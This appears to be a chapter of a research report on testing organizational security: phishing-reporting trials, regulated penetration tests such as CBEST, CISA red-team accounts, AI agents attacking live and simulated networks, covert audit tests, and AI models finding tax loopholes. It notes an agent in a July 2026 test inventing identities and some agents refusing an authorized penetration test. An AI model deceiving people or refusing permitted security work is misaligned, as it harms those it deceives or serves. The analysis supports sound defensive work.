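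Employees' reports of phishing help only if they arrive quickly and the security team can handle them. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave employees a button to report suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within 5 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, at least one of them within 5 minutes "with high probability". If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 minutes, that probability is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with 8, so it is safer to expect the first report within half an hour.

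The reporting rate also did not decline over the 15 months, although only 29% of participants ever reported anything. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails they received. Employees who mostly used one specialized program, such as shop staff at a till, reported 7.6%. A company can act on a difference like that more easily than on an overall click rate, for instance by putting a simpler reporting button where shop staff will see it.

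Employees also used the button to report real attacks, sending in 918 reports of malicious emails in the last five months. The company searched for similar messages and traced the reports to 252 large phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to check by hand. This is some of the best evidence that staff can protect an organization, and they didn't have to get better at resisting phishing to do it.

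Reporting has drawbacks, which Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) measured in *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* using 50,000 emails that staff had reported. About 35% were harmless, 26% were malicious, and 23% were the bank's own simulations. After a large wave of simulations, reports of harmless emails seemed to rise, but reports of malicious ones did not. The number of real attacks also varies, so this evidence is only suggestive. One burst of false alarms came from a genuine message that gave employees 60 minutes to change an expired password. Their suspicion was reasonable, and the simplest fix in such cases is for the organization to stop sending emails that look like phishing.

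At this bank, reporting an email also moved it to the deleted folder, so an employee who reported a genuine request had to retrieve it before acting on it. Doing and colleagues therefore recommend fast confirmation. At Tarn, a clerk who loses an hour each time they query a real invoice will probably stop querying invoices.

It is unclear whether training makes staff more likely to report phishing emails. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 9.7% of trained employees and 8.9% of untrained ones reported the email, a difference that could be due to chance. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting.

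A reporting system works best when many people receive the same email, because one alert employee can then protect the others. Even a good system is weaker against the attack Tarn most needs it to catch, a false notice of new bank details, because that email goes to one clerk, who is the only person able to report it. An AI that writes a different email to each employee could also make it harder to find the rest of a campaign from one report, though the messages might still share a sender or a link.

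Companies also have trouble simulating this kind of fraud. Lain and colleagues planned a ninth email for their first trial, with the attacker posing as the chief executive, but the company canceled it because it confused staff too much.

### What AI-written simulations might add

The four randomized trials described here all used emails that came from a vendor's library or were designed by people. The Braunschweig exercise used AI-written emails in a university's regular training, but its main results were click rates, not whether staff did better afterwards. So there is decent evidence that AI can produce simulations cheaply, but very little on whether employees learn more from them.

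There are reasons to expect a modest improvement at best. AI makes it easier to send more tests, but the problem at the hospital was that over half the lessons ended within 10 seconds, not that there were too few tests. More frequent tests might also add to the stress and resentment that testing can cause, and might even backfire if people learn that clicking leads only to a friendly page.

AI could help more with measuring whether training works, which requires simulated phishing emails of equal difficulty from month to month. A language model could write hundreds of variations on a few stories, and a company could test them on an untrained group and keep those with similar click rates.

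Ho and colleagues say they can't rule out that live instructors who explain each person's own mistake would do much better, if a company could afford them. A language model might give that kind of explanation for a few cents, but employees would still need to be persuaded to read it instead of closing the window.

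## Authorized attacks on whole organizations, by people and by AI

A phishing simulation usually ends when somebody clicks. In a threat-led penetration test, the testers continue, using whatever the click gave them to reach something the organization values while its defenders try to catch them. Unlike a click rate, these tests can show how a careless click, an unread alarm and a lax help desk combine. Professionals have run them on British financial firms since 2014. AI agents have recently become good at the technical half of the work, but researchers testing these agents have kept them away from staff.

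### How a regulator has a bank attacked

A test under the British scheme, CBEST, usually starts when a financial regulator writes to a bank, insurer or other important firm to request one. The firm then has 40 working days to get in touch. A firm can also ask for a test itself, and a regulator may request one after an incident.

Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, scoping starts with the regulator picking business services whose failure could threaten financial stability or seriously harm customers. (At Tarn, the equivalent would be paying suppliers.) The firm then lists the systems behind each service, and it agrees with the regulator on what the testers should try to do to them, such as altering data or interrupting the service.

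The firm then hires two accredited outside companies. One works out who would want to attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about its staff and systems, and uses this to write realistic attack scenarios. The other carries out the attacks on live systems, with the firm's permission so that the company doesn't break computer-crime law.

Very few people at the firm know about the test. A small control group of senior staff manages it, usually with only one expert for each system, and the Bank of England expects to be told immediately if the secret gets out. Because the firm pays the testers, the scheme requires them to report the firm if it warns its security team, keeps weak systems out of scope or presses them for a more favourable report.

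The control group can halt the test at any time, and the testers may have to stop where a real attacker would start doing damage. Physical attacks may be out of scope. The firm can also give testers who are making slow progress a "leg up", letting them start the next stage without finishing the last one. A test that ends with the testers inside the payment system therefore doesn't always prove that a criminal could have got there, and the board needs to know which stages the testers didn't finish.

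Help of this kind can also replace acts that testers aren't allowed to commit. The Bank of England's 2023 summary of CBEST findings mentions scenarios in which criminals blackmail an employee. The firm can simulate this by giving the testers an employee's level of access and seeing how far they get. At Tarn, this would show how much damage one blackmailed clerk could do.

The testers' draft report is normally due within two weeks after the test ends. It contains a summary for the board and senior executives, a separate one for technical leaders, and the detailed findings. The testers also give an opinion on how much further they could have got with more time. The test has no pass mark. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator comments on it and follows its progress.

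All this is slow. A CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average, and the repairs can take another 6 to 12 months or longer, so two years may pass between the letter and the last repair. (If the company gathering intelligence comes across a major weakness, it must tell the control group immediately.)

The European Union has adopted the same approach. *TLPT, CBEST and TIBER-EU*, an unofficial guide, describes how CBEST led to TIBER-EU, a common method from the European Central Bank in 2018, and then to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is binding law. Since January 2025, DORA has required the financial firms that authorities select to test their live systems this way, normally at least once every three years. Healy (2026), in *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services*, describes a general version for firms that test voluntarily, with at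 least two attack scenarios and a senior executive accountable for the test.

### Help desks that barely checked who was calling

The Bank of England (2025) summarized the weaknesses that testers exploited in 13 CBEST tests in 2025. Several involved people and routines. Staff fell for phishing and other social engineering, sometimes because job descriptions or social media had given the testers useful details. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or on open shared drives. Some help desks used "limited or no authentication", so the testers could get help without properly proving who they were.

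The help-desk finding is the closest available substitute for the live test that research on AI voices lacks. The attackers were human professionals rather than AI callers, but the help desks were real and belonged to firms that presumably spend far more on security than Tarn does. The Bank describes the problem as insecure protocols, not careless employees, so the weakness is procedural and the remedy is a new rule, such as always calling back.

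The Bank doesn't say how many firms had the problem, so it could be two of the 13 or all of them. It counts 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test, but not the failed ones, so the success rate is unknown too. Thirteen firms is also a small sample, and regulators don't choose them at random. Even if they did, 13 flawless tests would have a 25% chance of missing a weakness that one firm in ten had.

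### The same weaknesses three years running

The Bank publishes a summary every year, so it is possible to check whether the same problems return:

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords or other credentials stored where others could find them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive details in job descriptions or on social media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more access than their users need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
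| Networks without enough internal barriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who fell for phishing or other social engineering | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Help desks that barely checked callers | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Four of the six weaknesses appear every year, and in 2023 the Bank was already calling the network problems "a recurring issue". At first sight, organizations seem not to be fixing them.

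But the summaries don't name the firms, and the regulators probably test different ones each year. If every firm repaired everything its testers found, but the next year's firms started with the same faults, the list would look the same. The Bank publishes the summaries so that firms can learn from each other's tests, and the table is better evidence that they don't do this than that they ignore their own tests. The table could also hide a lot of progress, because a weakness that fell from twelve firms to four might still make the list.

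The new entry for help desks has a similar problem. Testers may have started trying help desks more often in 2025, after criminals had shown how well it works, without help desks having become any worse. The 2025 summary includes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about Scattered Spider, a criminal group that persuaded help desks to reset passwords. The Bank of England's 2024 summary already mentioned staff whom testers could manipulate into revealing passwords or login codes, but did not specify where they worked.

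The Bank seems to think that many repairs are too shallow. It warns that quick fixes often leave "underlying weaknesses unaddressed", and it advises firms to check that a repair works, not just that somebody has made it. The regulators see every firm's repair plan, so they could settle the question by publishing, without naming any firm, the share of findings that firms have closed and the share that return in the same firm's next test.

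### A weakness that management already knew about

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed accounts of two red-team tests it had run. Each account follows a single unnamed organization, so readers can see why a weakness stayed open.

The first organization runs critical infrastructure and had asked for the test, which lasted about three months and is described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. The testers began by emailing 13 carefully chosen employees. One employee ran the testers' malicious files, but a technical safeguard stopped the attack and raised an alert, which nobody read. The testers then found a hidden remote-control program on one of the organization's web servers and used it to get in. They eventually reached several of the organization's most sensitive systems.

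The program was probably left over from an earlier scheme in which the organization had invited outsiders to look for flaws. It provided a way in, and the organization's defenders didn't know it was there.

The organization already knew about the flaw behind it. The security team had told management that software on the server was outdated and insecure, and management had accepted the risk. After the team set up the scheme for outsiders, one of them broke in through the flaw, which helped win management's support for a protective filter. But the flaw was still open when CISA arrived. The team had set the filter only to monitor traffic, not to block it, and had no working process for checking whether the repair had succeeded.

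CISA concludes that the leaders "minimized the business risk" and misjudged both the likelihood of an attack and its impact. That seems fair for their first decision, although CISA doesn't give their reasons, and accepting a risk looks foolish after somebody has exploited it. The leaders are less to blame for what came next, since by then they had backed a repair, which failed because nobody tested it. The lesson for companies is both that executives should listen to their security staff and that repairs should be tested.

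Later in the test, the team displayed harmless imitation ransomware on nine employees' computers. Two people reported it, which was enough for the defenders to identify all the affected machines. Five others probably just restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working.

The second organization was a large federal agency, which CISA tested in 2023 without warning its defenders. The testers got in through a server with a known flaw and, separately, by phishing one employee. The security team didn't detect them in five months. After the testers told their contacts at the agency about the server, the agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch.

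Poor communication was part of the trouble. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange activity that the testers had caused, but the security team didn't know about the investigation. The defenders also left one kind of internet traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organization was monitoring it. Tarn's two approvers could fail in the same way.

The agency's defenders had also grown used to catching their own in-house red teams, which relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and got past nearly everything. Regular testing can train defenders to recognize a particular tester's methods, which is a danger for a company that runs the same automated attack every month.

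The agency did make repairs. It removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and changed over 85% of the passwords on such accounts. Two of those passwords had not been changed for more than eight years. CISA's team probably helped by working alongside the agency's staff for three months after the secret part of the test. Both organizations agreed to publication, so they may be more willing than most to face their problems.

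### AI agents against ten professionals

The most realistic test of AI attackers took place at a large research university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in the same live network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work. The team also tested two versions of its own system, ARTEMIS, which uses one AI model to direct others.

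Each valid finding earned points for its severity and its technical difficulty. These are some of the results, with the numbers of valid findings calculated from the published percentages:

| Tester | Valid findings | Score | Cost of AI per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 90.0 | – |
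| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, an existing agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | Not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 | – |

Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals and that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but these results come from different versions. The version that outperformed nine professionals cost $59 an hour, while the $18 version outperformed only five. Two of the existing agents refused the task and a third stalled, so those three found nothing.

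Lin and colleagues' scoring rewarded difficult attacks, while an ordinary client worries more about easy ones. This made little difference to the ranking of the better version of ARTEMIS, which would still have come second on severity alone and would have come third on difficulty alone. Luck is a bigger concern, since each version had only one scored run.

Together, the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, most of them each found by only one or two people. The best tester found 13, or 27% of the total, though the testers had less time than the one to two weeks a normal penetration test allows. A company that hires one tester and gets a short list of faults probably has many more.

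A second tester helps most if it fails in different ways from the first, which can make AI a useful addition to human testers. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with graphical screens. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers would not load its page.

The test did not cover people or procedures. Lin and colleagues classed phishing and social engineering as unsafe, and a member of the team watched every agent and could shut it down for trying them. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. One weakness, a mail server that would have let anyone send properly signed university email, could have helped an attacker deceive staff, but nobody tested whether staff would have believed such an email. ARTEMIS found this weakness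 only when the researchers gave it hints.

### Simulated companies and hacking puzzles

Researchers can give an AI agent more freedom on a network that nobody uses. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) used a simulated company network of five Windows servers, which human testers also use for training. The agent starts inside the network, as if an employee had already clicked on a malicious link.

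Happe and Cito explain that red teams often start outside a company with social engineering and try to stay hidden, so their experiment leaves out the stage that involves people. The network's "users" are only scheduled background activity, so they can't believe a false story or phone the security team.

The first agents took over some accounts but were unreliable. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a later study on the same simulated network, reports that they tended to go "down rabbit holes" and lost information between planning and acting. In a report on how to replicate the experiment, Happe and Cito (2026) write that a two-hour run with one pair of OpenAI models cost about $23 on average.

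Newer models did much better. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five runs each. Both models took over at least one of the network's three domains, or sections, in every run, and each took over all three in three of its five runs. Five runs are too few to compare how often the models take over all three domains, because three successes fit a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The costs differed more clearly, at $1.75 an hour for Gemini and $21.35 for Claude. Claude took over accounts more than twice as fast, but each account cost nearly seven times as much.

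Happe and Cito compare the simulated network to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company, which could easily describe Tarn. They think the network is now too easy to measure much further progress. So an intruder who gets past Tarn's clerk may need only a cheap AI model to complete the attack.

RAND, a US research institute, found a similar jump on hacking puzzles. In its earlier study, people with up to eight hours per attempt and help from the chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an AI agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a program got stuck.

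The RAND comparison changed two things at once, since the AI was newer and could act by itself instead of advising a person. The targets were also passive, with no defenders to notice an attack and no employees to deceive. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders.

### Using AI to check the repairs

Cheap AI testers may be most useful after a test, for checking whether the repairs worked. The infrastructure organization had a filter that wasn't blocking anything, and repeating the original attack on the day the filter was installed would probably have exposed this. A company wouldn't pay for a second CBEST just to check one filter, but it might pay to run an AI agent for an hour.

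But frequent retesting would cost more than the price of the AI. Running the cheaper version of ARTEMIS for ten hours a week would cost about $9,500 a year. If somebody watched it throughout, as in the university test, their 520 hours would add $31,200 at $60 an hour. Somebody would also have to weed out the false findings, which made up 5 of the 11 findings that version reported.

Every test can also leave something behind. Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding their simulated network after each run because the agent's attacks are destructive, but a real company can't rebuild its network every week. In the RAND tests, one AI model found another model's progress and used it to save time and money. A rogue agent could likewise use what an authorized test left behind, much as CISA's team did. A company that tests more often therefore has to clean up and verify the cleanup more often.

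An organization should also vary the attacker between tests, or its defenders may learn to catch only the one they have faced. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testing companies between CBEST assessments, partly to get different methods, and the same reasoning supports changing the AI model.

Some repairs can be checked without an AI agent. For the help desks in the 2025 findings, one authorized phone call would be enough. The caller asks for a password reset without giving the required proof of identity, and if the help desk agrees, the new rule isn't working.

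## Covert tests of officials, reviewers and approval procedures

An authorized tester who asks a help desk for a password reset without proof of identity is running a small covert test of how staff decide on requests. Auditors and academics have run much larger ones. They invent applicants whom the rules should exclude, submit their applications through the ordinary channel, and count how many succeed. The officials don't know about the test, so they treat these applications like any others.

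### What a false application can show

Suppose Tarn's auditor sends the Friday approver ten invoices from suppliers that don't exist. Each has a complete form and a matching purchase order, and the approver releases all ten. Tarn's rule requires nothing else, so the approver followed it and the rule is at fault.

Sending the same false application to many officials helps an auditor tell a bad rule from a careless person, since a single approval could be a slip. If twenty officials receive the application and seven approve it, the other thirteen presumably checked something that the seven didn't. If all twenty approve it, either the rule is weak or nobody has time to follow it, and the auditor has to read the rule and watch the officials work to find out which.

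Testers can learn what officials pay attention to by sending them applications that differ in one detail and randomly choosing which official gets which version.

### Buying a company with no name on it

A shell company exists only on paper. If nobody can trace its owner, it is very useful for moving criminal money, so international standards require the firms that set up companies to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman treat these firms as the main points where the standards are followed or broken.

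The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, according to the abstract of their *Global Shell Games* report. Sharman explains in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) that the team posed as 21 invented customers. Some looked harmless, while others looked like money launderers, corrupt officials or financiers of terrorism.

EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment, reports that firms failed to ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies. In 22%, they asked for no identifying documents at all.

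These are percentages of the replies, not of all the emails sent, so the 48% leaves out firms that in effect refused a suspicious customer by not answering. If, hypothetically, only half the emails had drawn a reply, 24% of all the emails would have drawn a noncompliant one. The experiment also involved no actual transactions, so some firms might have asked for a passport before taking any money.

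BYU News reports that firms were less likely to let a customer stay anonymous when the customer looked like a front for terrorism, or when the email mentioned the US tax authority by name. But when the email hinted at bribery or corruption, firms were on average more likely to relax the rules. Since firms reacted to some of these signals, at least some of them were reading the emails, so their failure to screen corrupt customers looks less like carelessness than a judgment about which customers might get them into trouble.

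EGAP reports that firms in tax havens followed the standards much better than firms elsewhere, and that firms in rich countries did worst. Allred, Findley and colleagues' *Anonymous shell companies*, a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied less than firms in developing countries. A regulator who chose where to inspect by reputation would probably have inspected tax havens first.

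### Health insurance for people who don't exist

For over a decade, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has covertly tested how the Affordable Care Act's online marketplaces approve applications for subsidized health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the federal marketplace, and some states run their own. GAO invented applicants with false details and applied for coverage.

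It reported the results in four publications with the same main title, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*: testimony from 2015, one report each on the 2015 and 2016 tests, and testimony from December 2025.

| Coverage year | False applications | Approved at first | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 11 | Subsidies of about $30,000 a year |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | Eight had failed the first online identity check |
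| 2016 | 15 | 15 | Three never took effect because the first payment failed |
| Late 2024 | 4 | 4 | Subsidies of about $2,350 a month |
| 2025 | 20 | 19 | 18 still had coverage in September 2025 |

In total, the marketplaces approved 59 of 61 applications, though GAO used some of the invented people more than once. One of the two failures happened because an insurance broker stopped responding to GAO, which hardly counts as a safeguard. (The table leaves out some smaller sets, including eight applications for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Seven of those eight ended in some form of coverage.)

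GAO cautions that these results are illustrative and don't generalize to all enrollees. They don't measure how common fraud is among enrollees. But a small test can show that a check isn't working. If the marketplace had a 50% chance of stopping each application like GAO's, independently of the others, it would approve 19 or more out of 20 in only about one of every 50,000 such tests.

Many of the approvals did not depend on anyone making a mistake. Officials told GAO that reviewers inspect documents only for obvious alterations, so a clean-looking forgery passes. The law also requires marketplaces to grant coverage while they resolve mismatches between an application and government records. In the late-2024 test, every deadline for sending documents fell after the coverage had expired at the end of the year. These are what auditors call deficiencies in design, like the missing second signature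 at Tarn.

Other approvals were plain errors. In 2024, the marketplace notified GAO that it had confirmed one applicant's income from documents GAO had never sent. In the 2016 tests, telephone staff cleared two applicants whose answers didn't match their forged paperwork. GAO could tell the two kinds of failure apart only because it recorded what the marketplace requested, received and accepted, not just the number of approvals.

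### Seven recommendations carried out

The 2025 testimony lists nine earlier recommendations to CMS on managing fraud in the marketplace, seven of which CMS carried out. The other two concerned subsidy payments that CMS either could not track or had since stopped making. Yet GAO says its new tests had similar results to the earlier ones.

This is less strange given that several of the seven called for a study, an assessment or better records. For example, GAO asked CMS to assess its fraud risks. In its 2018 assessment, CMS rated the risk from forged documents as low, while noting that GAO had already shown that forgeries worked. GAO also asked CMS either to make proper use of prison records or to accept applicants' word that they weren't in prison. CMS chose to accept their word because the records had produced too many false alarms. That may well have been sensible, but it didn't make the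 check stricter.

In October 2024, CMS began requiring verifiable Social Security numbers on applications that brokers submit through approved private websites. Two of GAO's applicants that month had invalid numbers and used brokers, and both got coverage after the brokers spoke to the marketplace's call center. The requirement was new, so later tests may go better.

GAO's invented applicants may also not resemble the most common attacker. The subsidy goes to the insurer, and an invented person can't use the coverage. But brokers can earn commissions on enrollments, and GAO found at least 160,000 applications in 2024 with changes that brokers had probably made without permission. In July 2026, GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reported that CMS's controls on brokers were still weak, and that complaints tied to confirmed unauthorized activity had more than quadrupled between 2023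 and 2025. Some state marketplaces require a one-time passcode to confirm the customer's consent. One of GAO's two recommendations suggests such a passcode. The department that oversees CMS accepted both, but CMS hadn't yet decided on any new controls.

Stricter checks also catch honest people. KFF's *Fraud in Marketplace Enrollment and Eligibility* (2025) describes a federal rule and a budget law that changed the standards for enrollment in 2025. Appleby's *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* (2026) reports that the government has since removed about 760,000 people from their plans in an anti-fraud drive and reinstated some of them. The government has given few details of how it decides whose coverage to cancel.

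A test that uses only false applicants can't detect when officials wrongly refuse honest ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 applications are false, and that a new check stops 90% of the false ones and 5% of the honest ones. It would stop 90 false applications and 495 honest ones, but GAO's method would measure only the improvement in stopping false ones. Testers could fix this by including some unusual but valid applications and counting how many the officials refuse.

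### Letters written by a machine

An early test with AI-written text also targeted CMS. The agency invites the public to comment online before it decides on certain state changes to Medicaid, and it must consider the relevant comments. Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted federal agencies to understand the potential consequences of their policies.

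In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes how, in October 2019, his program submitted 1,001 comments on a proposal from Idaho. The comments, written by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, made up 55% of the 1,810 that CMS received. On the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told CMS which comments were his and withdrew them.

He then showed a sample of comments to 108 people who had already passed a test with more obvious examples. They classified 49.6% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. They tended to answer "human" for both kinds of comment, giving that answer for 69% of the machine's comments and 67% of the human ones.

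Submitting 55% of the comments wouldn't have given Weiss 55% of the influence, because a public consultation isn't a vote. An agency that weighs arguments should learn little from reading the same argument a thousand times. Mass submissions more certainly harm the staff who have to read them all and the members of the public whose comments get less attention as a result.

CMS later said it had added safeguards because of the study, but it declined to give specifics, according to a 2021 WIRED article quoted by FORUM. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a second attempt would fail. Weiss had suggested puzzles that people can solve and programs can't, but acknowledged that programs eventually get past each new kind. He also suggested sending a code to each commenter's phone or email address, which would make it harder to comment anonymously.

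Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a larger test in 2020 and published it in 2023. Students wrote letters to state legislators on six political issues, and GPT-3 produced more letters based on them. The letters went to more than 7,100 legislators, who answered 17.3% of the human-written ones and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Kreps and Kriner write in their summary for Brookings that reply rates did not differ on three of the six issues.

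The headline overstates the findings. The experiment measured replies, but didn't ask anyone to identify the writer or test whether the letters affected votes. The students wrote their letters for the experiment, so the 17.3% reply rate also measures responses to fabricated letters. Legislators' offices were already vulnerable to such letters before AI, and GPT-3 reduced the labor needed to write thousands of them.

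Both tests are now outdated as measures of AI. Weiss had to read about 2,000 comments and discard half of them, work that a current model would mostly eliminate. Newer research has turned to the side effects. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) examines, among other things, how awareness of possible AI use affects political communication. If officials start to discount every well-written letter, people who wrote their own will be taken less seriously.

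### Faulty changes sent to Linux

Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet. Outsiders can propose changes to its core, called the kernel, and maintainers review each change before accepting it. The maintainers do the same job as the reviewer at Tarn's software supplier.

In their "hypocrite commits" project, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux maintainers without their consent by sending them deliberately faulty changes. According to an article from the news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five changes from two invented accounts. Three of the five contained real bugs. Of the other two, one was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and one turned out to be valid.

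In April 2021, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked other kernel developers to stop accepting changes from the University of Minnesota and to review everything it had contributed. An exchange that includes Machek (2021), *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes the central complaint that people at the university had sent changes in "bad faith" to test whether reviewers would catch them. Kernel developers rely heavily on contributors meaning well, and after the experiment they couldn't be sure which of the university's other changes were made in good faith.

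Linux developers had to recheck 435 contributions after a test with three faulty changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. At ten minutes each (a guess, and probably a low one), that would have taken over 70 hours. Developers had also begun removing the university's earlier contributions, but stopped removing most of them once the Linux Foundation's advisory board concluded that the recent ones appeared to be in good faith.

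The board found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This is reassuring about the harm done, but it is weak evidence of how good the reviewers are. Even if they had rejected all three faulty changes on their merits, reviewers who miss 30% of such faults would catch all three about one time in three.

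The Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose every faulty change and withdraw their paper. They apologized, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes recommendations that include an internal review process for proposed changes and a guide to best practices, which the Technical Advisory Board would write with researchers. The dispute over the researchers' conduct largely displaced their original question of whether a maintainer can spot a malicious change.

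That question was worth asking, because real attackers also target open-source maintainers, and the AI agent in AISI's July 2026 test invented identities for much the same purpose. The researchers could have asked a few senior maintainers for permission, as testers of a British bank ask its control group, and had them block any faulty change that got through review. This is harder in a volunteer project, because no employer can agree on everyone's behalf, but it would have avoided most of the damage to trust.

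### Who gave permission, and what changed

| Test | Permission beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | A university ethics board, but not the firms | No single body was responsible for a repair |
| Health insurance | GAO's authority as auditor, at lawmakers' request | CMS carried out most recommendations, but false applicants still got through |
| Public comments | None from CMS | CMS said it had added safeguards but gave no details |
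| Letters to legislators | None from the legislators | No shared procedure to repair |
| Linux changes | None from the maintainers | Extra reviews and guidance for researchers |

In a 2013 journal article, Findley, Nielson and Sharman mention the ethics clearance for the shell-company experiment. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that Republican lawmakers requested GAO's latest test.

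The best-designed of the five tests covered thousands of firms and used random assignment, but nobody was required to act on its results. GAO's samples were much smaller, but it could share its findings with CMS during the tests, make formal recommendations, and test again ten years later. That makes its results much harder to ignore, although an agency can respond to nearly every recommendation without fixing the weakness, as CMS did.

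None of these tests used an AI agent to run the whole process, from inventing applicants to recording the decisions. As with penetration tests, automation would probably help most with checking whether a repair worked, because a few false applications can prove that a check is broken but not that it works. If Tarn changes its rule and the approver then refuses all ten false suppliers, the true approval rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, Tarn would need 299 refusals in a row. An AI could write 299 false applications in an afternoon, but in addition to the Friday pile, the approver would need about 25 hours to read them at five minutes each.

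## Tests on written rules, simulated staff and AI agents doing staff work

A language model could look for gaps in Tarn's payment rules without sending the approver any false invoices. Tarn could also rehearse an attack on a simulated workforce, or on copies of any AI agents that handle its mail and money. None of these tests deceives a real person, so they avoid most of the trouble that the Linux experiment caused.

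### Laws with bugs in them

Schneier, who described attack trees in 1999, applied the idea of hacking to laws in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. A mistake in a law is a vulnerability only if somebody can gain from it. For example, a typo in the 2017 US tax law gave bereaved military families surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could use it to pay less tax.

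Schneier expected AI to find unknown loopholes, perhaps thousands of them, and thought the same tools would let anyone test a bill before it passed. He believed defenders would eventually win, after a dangerous period in which attackers could search all the old laws. Repairs are slow because passing any tax law is contentious in the US, and it can be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authorities should fix a mistake. A company like Tarn can change a rule with a memo, so Schneier's optimism suits companies better than legislatures.

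He also thought ambiguity would protect many human rules for some time, because someone would first have to put them in a form a computer could process. Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek were more confident about tax law. In *Shelter Check* (2022), they proposed an AI tool that would find unintended ways to save tax, so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down. They predicted that AI would do this from the legal text, without anyone coding the law by hand, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). They also warned in *Shelter Check* that if large accounting or law firms built the tool first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury".

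### Thirty-six tax schemes

A later paper by the same team, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), tested how close AI had come. The team wrote out 36 known tax schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours, and made a broken version of each by changing one step so that it could not work. They then asked four models whether each version was "viable", meaning it had a reasonable legal basis.

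| Model | Real schemes it called viable | Broken schemes it called viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

An expert would have rejected every broken scheme. The models missed almost no working schemes, but they also accepted many broken ones. When the researchers asked the stricter question of whether each scheme was legally correct, the first three models accepted none of the broken ones. But the researchers had kept rewriting the broken schemes until all three models rejected them, so this is not evidence of how well the models perform.

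Researchers also gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, some background facts and a goal, and asked them to invent schemes. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, since the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions or tax documents. One in 72 is a low rate, but each attempt costs little to run and both models are long out of date.

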